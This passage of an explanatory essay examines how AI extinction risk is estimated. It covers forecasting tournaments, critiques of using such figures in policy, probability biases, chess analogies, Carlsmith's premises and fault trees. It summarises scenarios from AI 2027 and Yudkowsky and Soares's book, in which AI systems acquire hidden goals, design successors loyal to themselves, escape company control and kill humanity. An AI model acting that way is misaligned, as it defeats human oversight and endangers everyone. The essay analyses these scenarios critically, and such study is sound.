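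A later project on AI alone brought together 22 people, some very worried and others sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the answer to the best question would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

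The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Severe harm could mean extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about how soon it would do such harm.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

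By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI had advanced much faster than either group expected. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes on four measures of AI progress, and experts had given 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

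This is weak evidence against the superforecasters' low figures for AI. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they count for less than four independent mistakes would. A forecaster can also misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill anyone.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than simple rules that predict no change or a continuation of current trends. Those rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. They would do equally well in every year before a catastrophe, but would miss the catastrophe itself. Combining the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the combined forecasts were still not clearly more accurate than assuming that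 current trends would continue.

The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on the short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. So far, they have found no significant link between that accuracy and how likely forecasters thought catastrophe or extinction was. More questions can be scored in 2030.

### Should governments use the numbers?

Other researchers already use these forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, weighs the benefits of scientific research against its dangers, and uses the tournament's figures on disease to estimate how much new technology adds to the risk of death. Readers who see only the final result could easily miss that it rests partly on a survey of opinion.

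Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such figures at all. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they call the tournament the best exercise of its kind, but they object that nobody can justify the numbers to a sceptic.

Nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI closely enough to justify an estimate, as records of similar drivers do for an insurer. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids, which nobody has seen strike, because they have counted thousands of small ones and understand the physics that connects the two. There is no such theory of how AI will develop or how societies will control it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates in the tournament differed at least a hundredfold. A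 quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's track record, though normally useful, is little help in judging forecasts of very rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that she never goes below 1%. She would give a one-in-a-million danger a 1% chance, overstating it 10,000-fold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts before the more accurate forecaster was 95% likely to have the better score. Someone with an excellent record on elections and wars could therefore still exaggerate the risk of extinction enormously.

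They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to spend months forecasting it. They ask governments to prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the danger. They object less to forecasts of milestones, such as test results or effects on jobs. The tournament's forecasters did badly on those milestones, but their errors were apparent within three years.

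Karger and Tetlock, two of the tournament's organisers, had anticipated part of the problem. Their 2022 paper with Atanasov, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describes ordinary forecasting tournaments as "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts" in this field, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

The case for using numbers anyway is that governments have to decide whether to restrict AI, and either choice implies an estimate of the risk. A minister who refuses to restrict AI because the risk is speculative has treated it as small, while one who imposes a moratorium has treated it as large. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point, asking how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The essay had placed the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a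 reasonable principle for a democracy, but it is a view about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and adopting it doesn't reduce the danger.

A written estimate also lets readers see its assumptions. Someone who disagrees with Righetti can change the share of people who would try, then recalculate the total. They couldn't do that with a word like "negligible" or "serious".

Some decisions, moreover, need only a very rough number. Righetti's reviewers thought that if AI passed his thresholds and nobody added safeguards, attacks by individuals and small groups would kill an average of between 550 and 250,000 people a year, with a median of 8,000. Suppose a safeguard cost $1 billion a year and halved that risk. At Righetti's value of about $8 million a life, it would be worth more than $2 billion even at the bottom of the range. A ban that removed the risk entirely but cost the economy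 $1 trillion a year would be worthwhile only if the true average were above about 120,000 deaths, near the top. The estimate is good enough to support the safeguard but nowhere near good enough to settle the argument about the ban. (The true figure could lie outside the range altogether, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out.)

The tournament's organisers asked how forecasters would divide an additional $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though they disagreed about the risk.

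In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking not only for a probability but also for the strength of the evidence that the disaster will happen and the strength of the evidence that it won't. He compares the problem to a die with three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank. Going by the visible faces, a reasonable guess at the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but only one of the six faces is known to have a star, and as many as four could have one.

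Two experts might both put the chance of extinction at 25%, even if one has solid evidence that it is unlikely but far from impossible and the other knows almost nothing and picked a number that felt right. A government that hears only "25%" can't tell them apart, although it would have good reason to act on the first expert's advice and to fund research before acting on the second's.

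## Why a detailed scenario persuades, and why it is improbable

Few people can picture a 3% chance of extinction. Two works published in 2025 gave readers a story instead.

### Two stories in which everyone dies

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By late 2027 its best system, Agent-4, has goals that differ from the company's. Researchers notice warning signs, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor to serve Agent-4's goals, American officials come to depend on that successor, and the American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a single system. People live in great comfort until mid-2030, when this system kills them because they are in the way of its expanding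 factories. In an alternative ending, the company slows down and humans stay in control.

The other story takes up one of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model named Sable and gives it a large set of maths problems. Sable escapes the company's control, and humanity eventually dies out.

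Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to their book, that their scenario "isn't a prediction", whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues call theirs a "best guess" and say they aimed for predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, but they also describe the task as impossible and the story as one of many possible futures. When they published it, they thought human-level AI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, though the midpoint of their forecasts was somewhat later. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, suggests reading the work both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to persuade.

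Yudkowsky and Soares explain why no such story is likely to come true as written. Each choice a writer makes may seem plausible, but after a few choices the whole path becomes very improbable. Suppose a story needs ten events, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is about 11%. With twenty such events, it is about 1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, "because many paths lead to the same destination". For example, anyone can predict that a shuffled pack will contain four aces without being able to predict the order of the cards. It doesn't follow that extinction is such an outcome. There are also a great many detailed stories in which humanity survives, and each of them is very improbable too. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a general argument that most of the probability belongs to the paths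 that end badly, and they can't provide it by describing one of those paths in detail.

### Too vague or too specific

In September 2026, Axios asked how, "exactly", AI would kill us all. Writers who warn of extinction soon face this question. If they don't answer it, critics call the danger vague, as Forlini did after Coxon's resignation. When they do describe a scenario, critics attack its weakest step, and the writers reply that the step was never essential.

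*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the theoretical arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book as vague, and objects that the book offers parables and a fictional AI where readers would expect evidence. The two complaints are compatible, because a story can be specific about what happens without giving any reason to believe it will happen.

Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to be specific anyway, because they thought the project would lose much of its value if they merely asserted that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some way to win. Writing out the details made them notice questions they had overlooked and let other people say where they thought the story first went wrong.

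Their AI never uses superhuman persuasion, partly because such claims make readers sceptical and partly because they were unsure it was possible. The plot would still work if the AI had only the political skills of an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Leaving out superhuman persuasion helps win over readers, and it also makes the story more probable, since the plot depends on one fewer assumption.

AI in Context changed more in its 40-minute video about Sable. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video cuts several plot points for simplicity and makes Sable more like existing models. In the book, Sable has abilities that no current system had, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. If the argument still holds after these changes, it did not depend on those details.

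### How an added cause makes an event seem likelier

A combination of events is never more probable than any one of them, but people often judge it to be. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports several experiments on this error, including one with professional forecasters.

In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

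Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake among 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, whom they asked about disasters in the coming year. One group's average estimate was a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group's average estimate was a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

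Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several statements about him by probability. Half of them saw a statement that he had killed an employee. The others saw that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and on average they ranked this as more probable, even though he could have killed for many other reasons. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to make an act seem more probable when it explains the act, seems fairly likely itself and does not come to mind immediately. The motive in "It killed everyone because they were in the way of its factories" fits this description fairly well.

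The Istanbul experiment shows that at least one of the two averages was wrong, but not which one. Each forecaster saw only one question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Reading about Poland may have alerted some of them to a real danger that the other group had forgotten. In that case, 0.47% could have been a sensible estimate and 0.14% far too low. These results therefore do not prove that people always overestimate the probability of the longer version.

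Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that something was feasible, but warned that using them as the main way to judge probability could be "highly misleading". Another reason they gave, besides the conjunction error, is that people tend to overrate the probability of an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, compared with one that can happen in many individually unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A reader of *AI 2027* may therefore be too ready to believe that all of Agent-4's schemes would succeed, and a reader of a developer's safety plan may be too ready to believe that the plan would work.

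Yudkowsky gave similar advice in *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the Istanbul experiment. He urged forecasters to be wary of the word "and" and to cut their estimate by a factor of at least four when they see it. A fixed factor is too crude, because a detail that is almost certain to be true barely lowers the probability. But the advice applies to the Sable scenario as much as to the forecast about Poland, and Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about their own scenario is consistent with it.

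Counting seems to work better than a penalty. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When they asked how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, 25% made the error. The error rate fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A reader of a scenario can similarly imagine 100 possible futures, count those in which AI takes control, and then count how many of those end in extinction.

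### Possibilities that nobody has listed

A detailed scenario can also make people underrate whatever it leaves out. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event. Replacing a general description with a list of particular cases, which they called unpacking, usually raises the judged probability. "Death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" tends to seem more likely than "death in an accident", although both mean the same thing.

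Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford and asked for the probability of each possible diagnosis. Half of the doctors were given two conditions and "none of the above", and they gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The others were given a list that also named three of the conditions "none of the above" had covered. They gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a combined 69%. The doctors gave the same set of illnesses less weight when none of them was named.

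If people think about AI in the same way, they will underestimate the chance of "some other way" when given a list of three or four routes to extinction. That supports people who worry about unlisted routes. But a long list doesn't necessarily give the right answer, because listing can also push estimates too high. The same researchers asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

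Both kinds of experiment show that mentioning a possibility makes it seem more probable, but they imply opposite corrections. Someone who has just read *AI 2027* should probably lower their estimate for that particular chain of events and raise their estimate for all the chains nobody has written down. The experiments don't show whether their total estimate should go up or down.

Listing the ways an event might fail to happen makes it seem less likely, according to Tversky and Koehler. A campaigner who describes six ways for humanity to die and none for it to survive will make extinction seem more likely, and a sceptic who lists six safeguards will make it seem less likely. A fair comparison would need about as much detail on survival as on extinction.

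Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some were told only that, some also saw a list of seven kinds of flea that could cause it, and some saw the list with a small percentage beside each flea, adding up to 58%. Across this and a dozen other experiments, people who saw the separate percentages judged the outcome less likely, even though they knew the total. So a briefing that names seven routes to extinction may alarm its readers, but adding a probability of 0.5% next to each may reassure them, even though the total risk could be as high as 3.5%.

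newellstreet, in *On AI Doom*, a Substack essay, argues that people dismiss extinction largely because they find it hard to imagine, and compares this with the start of the Covid pandemic. On 26 February 2020 the head of the World Health Organization observed that there were fewer than 3,000 cases outside China, among 6.3 billion people. Two months later more than 200,000 people were dead. This is a good example of neglecting a danger that was hard to picture. But disease specialists had described exactly how a pandemic would spread and had earlier ones to point to, so it is a weaker argument for taking an undescribed danger seriously.

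### Losing to a stronger player

People asked for a mechanism usually reply with a chess analogy. An ordinary player facing Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in the world, can be nearly certain of losing but can't say which moves will lead to defeat, because anyone who could foresee Carlsen's moves would be as good as he is. Kokotajlo and colleagues use this analogy to explain why their story becomes less reliable once its AI systems surpass the best humans.

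Chess ratings make this confidence precise. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, then:

weaker player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used the Elo formula to calculate a 1 in 500 chance of beating a master rated 2200 and a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Carlsen, rated 2853. The post gives the chess program Stockfish 14 a rating of about 3549. By the same formula, Carlsen would score about 1.8 points in 100 games against it, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. titotal cautions that the formula is crude for very large rating gaps.

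The comparison shows that a person can have good grounds to expect a result without knowing how it will come about. So it would be wrong to dismiss a warning about AI merely because the speaker can't name the final step.

The expectation of losing at chess, however, is based on thousands of recorded games, all played on the same board under the same rules, that measured the skill in question. No comparable measure exists of the ability to take over the world. AI systems have beaten people at many separate tasks, which is evidence of growing ability, but it takes a further argument to conclude that they would win a contest that has never been played.

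Chess also lacks most of what makes action difficult. Both players see the whole board, and a move always works, takes no time to carry out and uses up no materials. Outside chess, a plan may be held up by a six-month experiment, an out-of-stock part or an absent worker. Thinking faster helps with these problems but doesn't eliminate them, and the delays give other people time to notice the plan.

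A commenter in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a discussion of titotal's post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the world is too chaotic for intelligence to decide a single contest reliably. Someone much cleverer than a meteorologist would still struggle to forecast the weather a year ahead any better than the meteorologist could. This holds for forecasts that are never revised, but a patient opponent could change its plans as events unfolded, wait for a good moment, and perhaps try again after a failure.

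The starting positions differ too. Chess players begin with equal pieces, and a strong player who starts without a queen can lose to a weaker one. People now have a large advantage over an AI, because they run the power stations, factories and armies, and the AI would first need robots or human helpers to do physical work. People can also choose not to build the system, or limit what it can reach. The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on people giving up these advantages voluntarily, because the AI is useful and a rival is close behind.

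In chess, fixed rules also protect the weaker player. Magnus Carlsen can't take back a bad move, bribe the referee or introduce a new piece. newellstreet compares people to chimpanzees preparing for a war against humans. The chimpanzees might at best worry about swords and would never think of guns. A superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics, but nobody knows how much those laws allow, or whether any comparably surprising technology remains to be discovered.

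Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that physical work takes time. In their scenario, AI surpasses people at every mental task by the end of 2027 but does not kill them until mid-2030, after building a huge industrial base. They assume that an economy run by robots could double in size in about a year, compared with roughly twenty years for the world economy today, and they point out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. They say these growth rates are hard to predict. If the true doubling time were five years, people would have much longer to change course, if they saw a reason to.

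Even if the chess argument is right, it applies only once someone has built a far more capable AI whose goals are incompatible with human survival. A review in Lawfare found the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The chess argument addresses only the second. newellstreet guesses, by a method the essay calls "deeply unscientific", that there is a 24% chance that people will develop something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Anyone who accepts that figure can't put the chance of extinction by such a system above 24%, even if they are certain it would win.

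### Can anyone refute a route that nobody has described?

The most serious objection to leaving the route unspecified is that it can make the prediction impossible to test. Suppose a critic shows that one proposed method of killing everyone would fail, and a believer answers that a superintelligence would choose another. The believer can repeat this answer each time the critic rules out a method. If no finding about any method can lower the believer's estimate of the risk, the estimate doesn't depend on evidence about methods.

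The laws of probability partly support the critic. If learning that a particular route would work should raise someone's estimate of the chance of extinction, then learning that it wouldn't work must lower that estimate, though perhaps only slightly if they never gave the route much weight. Believers can't count evidence that AI makes biological attacks easier as support for their view and then call it irrelevant that RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

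Believers can reply that their premises are testable even if the last step is not. Researchers can check whether training gives AI systems the goals that developers intended, whether people can detect deception, and how well AI systems handle long projects involving real materials and uncooperative people. Consistently reassuring results on all three should make believers less worried. But believers seldom say in advance which results would change their minds, or by how much, and critics have reason to complain until they do.

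*AI 2027* is easier to check than most warnings because it attaches dates to events. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they made concrete predictions partly so that people could later judge who had been right. One of them published a shorter scenario in August 2021. By their account, it correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and AI models that reason step by step, all more than a year before ChatGPT. That record is a good reason to take the group seriously about the pace of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would seize power or kill anyone, because none of those predictions tested that.

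Critics can point to earlier predictions of disaster that failed. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He also mentions Malthus, who expected population to outrun food supplies, and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Yet Shariatmadari concedes that someone who is overconfident, inconsistent and habitually predicts doom can still be right.

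newellstreet went through past alarms and found only one, nuclear weapons, that resembled AI in causing long-lasting fear of extinction among experts. The fear that a particle collider would create a black hole was mostly confined to the public. The computer failures of 2000 were a real problem that organisations spent an estimated $300–600 billion fixing, so their absence doesn't show that the warnings were foolish. This is a fair answer to the claim that experts are always predicting the end of the world, but with so few comparable cases nobody can calculate how often such warnings come true. A failed date is good evidence against a forecaster's confidence in dates and weaker evidence against the danger itself.

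### Reasons for leaving out the details

Some writers don't specify how AI would cause mass deaths because they think discussing the method distracts readers. newellstreet argues that there are innumerable possibilities and that debating any one of them "is missing the forest for the trees". The essay still sketches an example as a proof of concept, which suggests that it is hard to persuade people without one.

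Others, such as the scientists who ran the 2022 drug-discovery experiment, withhold details because publishing them could help an attacker. This is a good reason, but the public then has to trust a claim it can't check. Governments could reduce that problem by having independent specialists examine the details in private and publish only their conclusions.

Private review would help only if the writer had a specific method to submit. A writer who says that a superintelligence would find a method beyond human understanding has no dangerous details to hide, so the need for secrecy can't justify the gap in the argument.

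## From single routes to a total

Suppose a forecaster studies ten routes to human extinction and gives each a 0.5% chance of succeeding this century, meaning that it would kill everyone if nothing else did so first. The chance that at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, depending on how the routes are related.

Suppose ten routes each have a 0.5% chance of succeeding. If they all succeed in exactly the same futures, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 0.5%. If no two ever succeed in the same future, the total is 10 × 0.5%, or 5%. If they are independent, humanity has a 99.5% chance of escaping each one and a 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1%, chance of escaping all ten, so the total is 4.9%.

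Real routes probably share causes. Suppose that all ten require people to lose control of AI first, that the chance of losing control is 10%, and that each route then has a 5% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 0.5% chance overall (10% × 5%). If people do lose control, and the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 40.1%. Multiplying that by the 10% chance of losing control gives a total of 4.0%.

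Suppose someone proves that one of the ten routes is impossible. With the shared precondition, the chance that the other nine all fail if people lose control is 0.95⁹, or 63.0%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 37.0% if people lose control, and 3.7% overall.

| How the ten routes are related | Total | Total with one route ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed in the same futures | 0.5% | 0.5% |
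| All need one precondition | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Independent | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| No two succeed in the same future | 5.0% | 4.5% |

With the shared precondition, ruling out a route that had a 0.5% chance lowers the total by only 0.3 percentage points, because in some futures another route would have succeeded anyway. Halving the chance of losing control would lower the total to 2.0%, which is more than anyone could achieve by ruling out five of the ten routes. (Routes can share a late step too, as nuclear war and some pandemics share famine.)

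Two people can therefore agree about every route and still give totals that differ tenfold.

### Blocking a route when someone can choose another

The table treats the routes as things that happen. A person or an AI system that wanted everyone dead would choose among them.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that such an actor makes an attempt, picks one of the ten routes at random and has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each route again has a 0.5% chance (10% × 10% × 50%), and the total is 5%. If governments block one route completely and an actor who would have picked it gives up, the total falls to 4.5%. If the actor switches to an equally promising route instead, the total stays at 5%, even though the blocked route's probability has fallen to zero. If the second choice has only a 30% chance of succeeding, the total is 4.8%.

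Sienicki and Sienicki warn that although blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from one pathway, analysts have to examine alternative pathways before claiming that the overall risk has fallen.

Switching between routes matters only when an actor is choosing among them. No one is choosing a route when a warning system fails or an economy pollutes as a by-product, so preventing either harm removes nearly all of its contribution to the total. Blocking one route still helps against a determined actor if the remaining routes are harder. But halving the chance that anyone makes the attempt would halve the total in this example, whichever route the actor preferred.

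### Carlsmith's six premises

A figure like the 0.5% for each route usually comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps along that route. The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six probabilities to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070.

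| Premise | Chance, given the earlier ones | Chance that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands what power would let it do, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building such AI so that it would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that would, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
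| Some of the AI in use seeks power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 5% is the probability that people permanently lose power, which they could survive, so it is not an estimate of extinction. The premises don't specify how AI would take power. Carlsmith mentions weapons and indifference to the conditions people need to live, but also peaceful means such as selling useful services. His fifth premise therefore covers many routes, including some that nobody has described. The estimate excludes other causes, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

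By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. The estimate is the product of six probabilities, so modest increases of 6 to 12 percentage points in each of the first five would double it. Changing a single premise may have much less effect. For example, treating the first as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives only 7.9%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

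### Does multiplying many stages force a low answer?

Yudkowsky thinks this style of reasoning tends to produce answers that are far too low, and in 2016 he named it the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance at each, which comes to 1.6%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's figures he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

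Yudkowsky describes three errors people make when they estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. First, they use the ordinary chance of each stage instead of its chance given that every earlier stage has happened. For example, a candidate who has won for months is stronger than anyone had thought, and so is more likely to win the later stages. Second, they forget that the outcome may be reachable without every listed stage. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, even for stages that are almost certain, so listing enough stages can make any event look improbable.

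The last error can be shown with numbers. If an event has a 50% chance and someone divides it into ten stages, the stages' probabilities must average 93% to give the right total. A cautious person who never gives a stage more than 90% will get 35% at most, or 12% at most if they divide the same event into twenty stages.

Yudkowsky had earlier urged forecasters to lower their estimates whenever they saw the word "and". The two warnings are compatible, because people who enjoy a detailed story may forget to multiply the probabilities of its steps, and those who remember may still use the wrong values.

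He also cited, as an egregious example, Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had looked for alternative paths and found them much less likely. Kaufman also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. Others noted that the name makes it easy to dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it, and one recalled that leading forecasters in a large tournament had used the method all the time.

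Kaufman's defenders are right that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but conditioning properly is hard in practice. One commenter observed that Kaufman gave the early stages, in which a company freezes someone and keeps them frozen, only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. It would be hard for anyone to make that adjustment for each of about thirty stages. But Silver's failure is a single case that Yudkowsky chose after the fact, so it doesn't show how often the method goes wrong.

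Carlsmith knew of this criticism and tried other versions of his argument. One with three premises again gave about 5%, and versions about how things could go well gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This is a weak check, because he deliberately made the answers consistent and admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also treats his figure as a lower bound, since AI could cause such a catastrophe even if some premises were false, and would add a percentage point or two for that. He defends the method by arguing that a forecaster who uses very few premises, or goes straight to the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen.

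A more extreme case is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), in which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten factors to get a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They ask whether their framework is a trick, and test it by making the same kind of estimate for 2100, which comes out at 41%. Ten factors must average about 91% to give that result, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were evidently willing to use high probabilities, and their method did not force a low answer.

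"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, and its total could be wrong. It gives a 60% chance that researchers will develop the necessary algorithms in time. One reader objected that this figure already allowed for many of the things that go wrong in complicated projects, and that later factors seemed to count them again. But even if the algorithms were certain, the total would rise only to about 0.7%, so anyone who thinks the true figure is 50% has to reject several of the factors.

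Forecasters now expect related milestones much sooner. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. This suggests that some of the ten factors were too low. It does not refute the 0.4%, because the milestone is easier to reach than AI that does nearly all valuable work cheaply, and the new date is itself a forecast.

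### Fault trees

A fault tree represents a danger that can arise in several ways better than a chain does, because it allows for branches. Engineers use fault trees to assess nuclear power stations. The outcome to be avoided, called the top event, sits at the top, and the events that could produce it sit below, joined by gates. Everything under an AND gate must happen, so the analyst multiplies conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith did. Under an OR gate one event is enough, and the probabilities combine as they did for the ten routes.

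Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree for one scenario, in which AI repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses people and can dominate the world. Near the top are six conditions under AND gates:

- Such an AI is possible.
- People build the first version.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
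- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

In the model, preventing any one of these would prevent the catastrophe. Further down, the tree branches into alternatives. For example, people could build the first version by designing something new or by copying the human brain in software.

The choice of gate, AND or OR, can matter more than the numbers. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself, but they did not know whether any one would be enough or all four were necessary. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing and one working measure is enough, the AI has a 6% chance of being unsafe, because all four would have to fail. If all four are necessary, the chance rises to 94%. Barrett and Baum marked such gates "AND/OR?" and suggested that an analyst could give each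 possibility a probability.

They put no probabilities in the tree because they thought too many were highly uncertain. Even without numbers, the tree can show which steps several branches share and where a single measure might help with more than one branch. For instance, review boards that assess risky research could affect every way of building the first version, though perhaps not equally.

Barrett and Baum also chose not to define the "major global catastrophe" at the top of their tree. Sienicki and Sienicki define their outcomes more carefully. In their full formula, Q is the chance that humanity, once a catastrophe has begun, avoids not only extinction but also irreversible collapse and the permanent end of human influence. They then add a branch for losses that involve no catastrophe:

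P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

The last term includes a slow transfer of power to machines in which no disaster occurs. Anyone who counts only disasters sets this term to zero, perhaps unintentionally.

Q can also mislead on its own. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, of which 100 contain a catastrophe and 10 of those end in permanent loss, so Q is 90%. A new safeguard prevents 60 of the catastrophes from which humanity would have recovered and two of the 10 that would have ended in permanent loss. The chance of permanent loss by this branch falls from 1% to 0.8%, but Q also falls, to 79%, as if humanity had become worse at recovering.

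Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for these terms. They also say that the causes they list (AI acting against its designers' intentions, misuse, careless organisations and competition) are neither independent nor mutually exclusive, so adding up their probabilities would not give the correct total.

### Routes that are missing from the list

Combining the estimates for ten routes gives the chance that at least one of those ten causes extinction. The total also includes the chance that none of them does but something else does. Leaving that out means assuming that the list is complete.

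Barrett and Baum dealt with this problem by adding boxes labelled "other" throughout their tree, including for other kinds of AI and other ways for safety measures to fail. This avoids implying that the tree lists every possibility, but anyone who wants a total still has to estimate a probability for each of these boxes without any cases to count.

Searching for unlisted routes can provide some evidence of how complete a list is. After readers had discussed his cryonics estimate at length, Kaufman removed most of the probability he had set aside for "other" failures, because he had become more confident that his list was nearly complete. If many knowledgeable people search for new routes to extinction and find none, that should likewise lower the probability given to unlisted routes, but not to zero, especially for routes that depend on science nobody has done yet. Outsiders also can't tell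 whether the search has found anything, because responsible people who found a route would keep it to themselves.

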